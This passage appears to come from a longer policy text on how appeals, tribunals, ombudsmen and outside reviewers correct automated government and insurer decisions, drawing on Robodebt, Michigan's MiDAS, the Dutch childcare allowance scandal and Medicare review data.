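When an agency's own reviewer rejects an appeal, the claimant needs an outside body to review her case. That body may restore her benefit, but the agency's software will keep making the same mistake about other people until someone fixes it. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, people had a right to appeal, but public agencies still made the same kinds of mistake for years.

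### From the agency to a court

Most appeals start with internal reconsideration, in which another agency employee reviews the decision. This is quick and cheap, and it is often enough to correct errors such as a mistyped income or an overlooked letter. Higher levels of appeal differ in what they examine and what they can change.

| Level | What it examines | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | The facts, usually under the agency's own reading of the law | The decision in this case |
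| Ombudsman or complaints examiner | How the agency behaved, in one case or in thousands | Usually nothing directly, because it can only recommend |
| Independent medical reviewer | Whether a treatment meets the coverage rules | The refusal in this case |
| Tribunal | Facts and law afresh, often with new evidence | The decision in this case |
| Court | Mainly whether the decision was lawful | The decision, and how agencies must read the law in future |

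An ombudsman has less power over a single case than a tribunal, but can investigate a whole programme without waiting for anyone to appeal. Some complaints bodies aim both to decide individual complaints fairly and to improve the service complained about. One is the UK's Independent Case Examiner (2025), who reviews complaints about the Department for Work and Pensions.

British benefit claimants normally have to ask for internal reconsideration before they can go to a tribunal, and tribunals change many of the decisions upheld on reconsideration. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that tribunals closed about 22,000 social security and child support cases between October and December 2025. They held a hearing in 66% of these cases and revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 58% of the cases heard. The number of open cases had grown by a quarter in a year, so a claimant with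 a good case might wait a long time to win.

### What an outside reviewer needs

An outside reviewer needs an employer that does not profit from refusals or suffer from reversals. The companies in Medicare's WISeR programme would fail this test because they earn money when they refuse treatment. Reviewers need separate management as well as separate pay, since a reviewer will hesitate to criticise a department whose head decides her promotion.

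The reviewer also needs access to the full record. The agency holds the files, the software's rules and any legal advice about them, so a reviewer who can only request documents will see only what the agency chooses to send. She also needs the power to make decisions that bind the agency, because a recommendation may be enough for an agency that wants to improve, but an agency that is defending its method can ignore it.

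A reviewer may have all of this and still be able to change only one case. Most appeal bodies can correct a result but not the rule that produced it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people will accept the authority of automated systems only if an impartial body can review decisions and correct both.

### When a refusal goes to an outsider automatically

Under Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own refusal on appeal must forward the case to an outside body called the Independent Review Entity, even if the patient does nothing. This helps patients who may be too ill or discouraged to begin another appeal. If the outside body overturns the refusal, the insurer must authorise the care.

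The HHS Office of Inspector General suggests in *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) that outside review may also make insurers more careful at the first appeal, a possible "sentinel effect". An insurer that expects an outsider to check its work has a reason to correct its mistakes first. The inspector general compared the programme with Medicaid managed care, where only 14 of the 37 states surveyed offered an outside medical review and patients had to request it.

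| In 2019 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the insurer refused | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Appealed refusals the insurer reversed | 82% | 36% |
| Upheld refusals that went to an outside medical reviewer | All | 5%, in states that offered it |
| Refusals the outside reviewer reversed | 9% | 46% |

Outside reviewers directly changed very few results in either programme. Of every 100 appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed 82 and the outside body reversed about two of the other 18. In the Medicaid states with outside review, insurers reversed 36 of every 100 if they behaved like other Medicaid insurers. Patients took about three of the remaining 64 to an outside reviewer and won one or two. So if outside review explains the difference between the programmes, it works almost entirely by changing what insurers do beforehand.

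The comparison can't prove that it does. Medicaid insurers refused more than twice as large a share of requests as Medicare Advantage insurers did, and their patients were poorer and may have needed different treatments. The federal government also audited a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals every year, whereas only 13 of the 37 states regularly did this for Medicaid. And Medicare Advantage insurers might reverse more refusals because their first decisions are worse.

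Even the 9% figure is ambiguous, since the insurers may have left few mistakes for the outside body to find, or the outside body may trust insurers too much. The figure also isn't comparable with Medicaid's 46%, because Medicaid patients chose which refusals to pursue and presumably chose those where they had a stronger case. A better test would be to introduce automatic forwarding in some states before others, then compare how the same insurers behaved before and after.

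The inspector general recommended automatic outside review for Medicaid, and the federal agency in charge did not say whether it agreed. *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), by MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, proposed a weaker version. It recommended that every state offer outside review to patients who choose it, and that states be allowed to make review automatic in some cases. This might reach few people, since patients took only 5% of upheld refusals to outside reviewers where that option existed. But even automatic review starts only after a first appeal, and Medicaid patients appealed just 11% of refusals.

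### Robodebt and the rulings nobody published

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued despite hundreds of tribunal rulings against it. Its debt notices relied on income averaging. The system divided the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual pay of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had A$500 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on the benefit. If she couldn't show otherwise, she would owe money. The government's lawyers advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

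People could challenge these debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Emilios Kyrou, a Federal Court judge who now heads the tribunal's successor, describes how it handled them in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. In March 2017 one member, Professor Terry Carney, ruled the method unlawful. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing, but the department did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered.

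The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling, yet the department kept averaging. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The second tier usually published its decisions, but claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later Royal Commission's conclusion that the lack of appeals shielded the government from bad publicity.

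The rulings did not reach the head of the department either. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch testified that 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The staff had other work, but a few people could have sorted the department's defeats by reason and told its head that hundreds concerned the same method.

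An ombudsman's investigation also failed to correct the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and the department resumed it after a pause. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because criminal courts could not use the key admissions.

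The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). There had been roughly one critical tribunal decision for every thousand people wrongly billed.

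### Australia's new tribunal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier decisions and that agencies bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since made the recommended changes concerning the Ombudsman. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

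Parliament also replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which began on 14 October 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant points of law or policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members normally have to consider. The president must also report systemic issues to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the government defunded in 2015 and Parliament has now revived.

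Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle. His claim about Robodebt is also hard to test, and he runs the tribunal himself.

Kyrou (2026) reports in *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues* that he had issued only two notices under the reporting duty by July 2026, although the tribunal closes more than 65,000 cases a year. The first concerned whether an agency should follow the tribunal's reading of a law in later cases while appealing against that reading. The social services department had refused to, and the High Court eventually agreed with the department about the law. Had the department complied, it would have applied a mistaken reading to every similar case until the High Court ruled.

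That is a good reason not to make every tribunal ruling binding on everyone at once. But it doesn't excuse the department's conduct in Robodebt, where it kept using the method without appealing the rulings against it. An agency that thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal openly and stop collecting money from people in the same position until the appeal ends.

The second notice concerned family benefits. The tax office automatically uses people's tax refunds to repay alleged overpayments, even if they have already agreed a repayment plan or need the refund for essentials. A member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern and reported it. The two agencies involved argue that the tribunal can't review these offsets, because neither agency makes a reviewable decision when one occurs. If they are right, an agency could make some automated steps impossible to appeal. The council opened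 an inquiry in November 2025, and it was still going on eight months later.

### MiDAS and the missed deadline

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS software in October 2013 and, until August 2015, used it to accuse people of fraud without anyone checking the accusations. People had 30 days to appeal, and many lost their chance because they did not see the notice in time. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

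Lawsuits and an audit forced the agency to re-examine its fraud findings. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. Software alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and the 85% error rate given earlier applies to these. The 93% error rate came from a previous review of about 22,000 automated findings.

Employees had taken part in the other 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. If Michigan had reopened only the fully automated cases, it would have left about 9,900 false accusations uncorrected. A state that repairs an automated system therefore shouldn't assume that the cases its staff helped decide are correct.

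The agency refunded about $21 million, but compensation for the harm took longer. In July 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the claimants sued.

### The Dutch courts and the strict reading

In the Dutch childcare allowance system, people took part at every stage and parents used their right to appeal, but the courts still failed them. Parents received the allowance in advance and had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk and passed those with the highest scores to staff. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.

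The officials who handled these cases often demanded repayment of the whole year's allowance over a small irregularity. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. The size of the demand was a matter of law, so a more accurate risk model would not have reduced it.

Parents objected, and some waited more than a year for an answer. When parents went to court, the tax authority did not always hand over complete files. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law required the authority to reclaim everything. Lower courts mostly followed it, although some judges thought the results too harsh. These judges were paid and managed separately from the authority and could make binding decisions, but they believed the law did not let them help.

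Warnings from outside the courts did not stop the demands either. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families from the same investigation and also recommended compensation, which he had no power to order.

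On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and allowed repayment in proportion to what had gone wrong. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the judges could have read it this way earlier. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts, and the government resigned a month later. In 2021 the Council acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

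The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

### When reversals should set off an alarm

An agency can learn from the appeals it loses only if it records why it lost them. The code "new evidence" is too broad because it would cover both a hospital letter and a corrected payslip. The hypothetical benefits agency could use narrower codes, such as "in hospital", "letter went to an old address" or "income mistyped". It should also count the cases it concedes before a hearing, because otherwise it could hide a fault by settling.

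The agency then needs a way to tell a pattern from bad luck. Suppose it receives 200 appeals a month and usually reverses 10% of the decisions, so that it expects 20 reversals. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies by chance, is

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.24.

Three standard deviations above the usual number is 20 + 3 × 4.24 = 32.7, so 33 or more reversals should trigger an investigation. If nothing had changed, chance would produce that many about once in 29 years. An agency that watched 50 rules this way, each with 200 appeals a month, would have a false alarm roughly every seven months, which seems acceptable.

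With fewer appeals, the agency could easily miss a serious fault. The table applies the same method to a hypothetical fault that doubles the true reversal rate to 20%.

| Appeals a month | Usual reversals | Reversals that trigger an investigation | Chance of a trigger in the first month of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 33 | 91% |
| 50 | 5 | 12 | 29% |
| 20 | 2 | 7 | 9% |

An agency with 20 appeals a month could combine ten months of them, but the fault might then go unnoticed for most of a year. Discouraging appeals therefore denies some people a remedy and makes the agency less likely to find out that its system is broken.

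An alarm is only a reason to investigate, since reversals may also rise when a charity starts helping people write appeals or a lenient reviewer joins the office. The codes help distinguish a faulty rule from a lenient reviewer, because the rule should raise one kind of reversal while the reviewer would probably raise several.

The trigger would also miss a system that was faulty from its first day, because the mistakes would already be part of the usual rate. Averaging was questioned in 79% of the 545 Australian decisions on it, so a month at that rate would have looked normal. The agency also needs a fixed ceiling, such as a success rate of one quarter, above which it automatically investigates the rule being appealed. A reasoned ruling that a method is unlawful should be enough to start an investigation, since it may apply to everyone the method affected.

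### Reopening the cases of people who never appealed

Suppose the alarm goes off at the invented agency after 36 reversals in a month, 21 of them coded "in hospital". The agency should first suspend automatic benefit stops for unanswered letters, so that no more people are affected. It can still stop benefits for other reasons.

Then it has to find the people it has already harmed. If it stopped 4,000 benefits that month and 200 people appealed, 3,800 did not. Hospital stays explained 21 of the appealed cases (10.5%). Even if they were only a third as common among the people who didn't appeal, they would account for another 133 wrongful stops, over six times as many as the appeals corrected.

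If the agency wrote to all 3,800 people inviting them to apply, it would probably miss many of them, since people who did not see one letter may not see the next. It could telephone them instead, which would cost £152,000 at the earlier figure of £40 a check. If the checks caught 60% of the mistakes, they would restore about 80 people's benefits and prevent up to £400,000 of harm, though less if the agency waited until the rent arrears had built up.

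Australia's government repaired Robodebt partly by withdrawing the debts and promising to refund everyone, including people who had never complained. It had repaid A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 judgment. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action.

That settlement did not last, because the claimants had agreed to it without seeing important evidence. The judge who approved it found little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered more, and in 2024 two members of the class asked to reopen the settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). A court, like an ombudsman, can therefore lack part of the record.

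Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, but only for eligible people who had registered by May. SBS puts their number at about 125,000, less than 30% of the 433,000 people the government had wrongly billed. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments for individually assessed losses should begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

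Registration makes sense for someone who claims that a debt made her ill, because the government can't know this without evidence, but it makes less sense for the fixed payments. The notice listed proposed payments of between A$750 and A$1,750 for most people whose money the government had taken, without proof of further loss, and the government could have identified these people from its records. The settlement also binds people who neither registered nor opted out, so they get no new money and can't sue over the same claims.

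### Justifying a system before using it

All these repairs begin after people have lost money. Green doubts that individual reviewers can make up for a bad algorithm, and proposes that government agencies justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before using either in high-stakes decisions.

Under his proposal, the agency first writes a report on whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, might be unacceptable however accurate the software is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency may rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm when the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should normally decide alone unless research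 shows that the algorithm helps them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have people oversee an algorithm must also show that they can. He suggests testing how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. The agency would publish its report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the system starts. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

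Robodebt would have struggled to meet Green's requirement for evidence that a system measures what it is supposed to measure, because annual pay divided by 26 is a poor measure of what a casual worker earned in a particular fortnight. Public review also matters, because Robodebt had institutional approval. Cabinet's budget committee accepted it in March 2015, based on a proposal that did not mention averaging. Welfare lawyers who read an honest public description might have recognised the problem at once.

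An agency could still leave unfavorable facts out of a public report, so the reviewers need access to the legal advice and the software's rules. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make such rules available to independent experts and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Public approval may also make a flawed system look respectable, as Green argues human oversight does, particularly if a busy council approves a technical report it has not understood.

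His proposal covers government agencies, so it would not apply to private insurers or lenders unless lawmakers extended it. It would also need to cover the legal rules that a system helps enforce. Dutch officials could have used a fair, accurate and publicly approved risk model and still demanded €10,000 from a parent over a missing €200.
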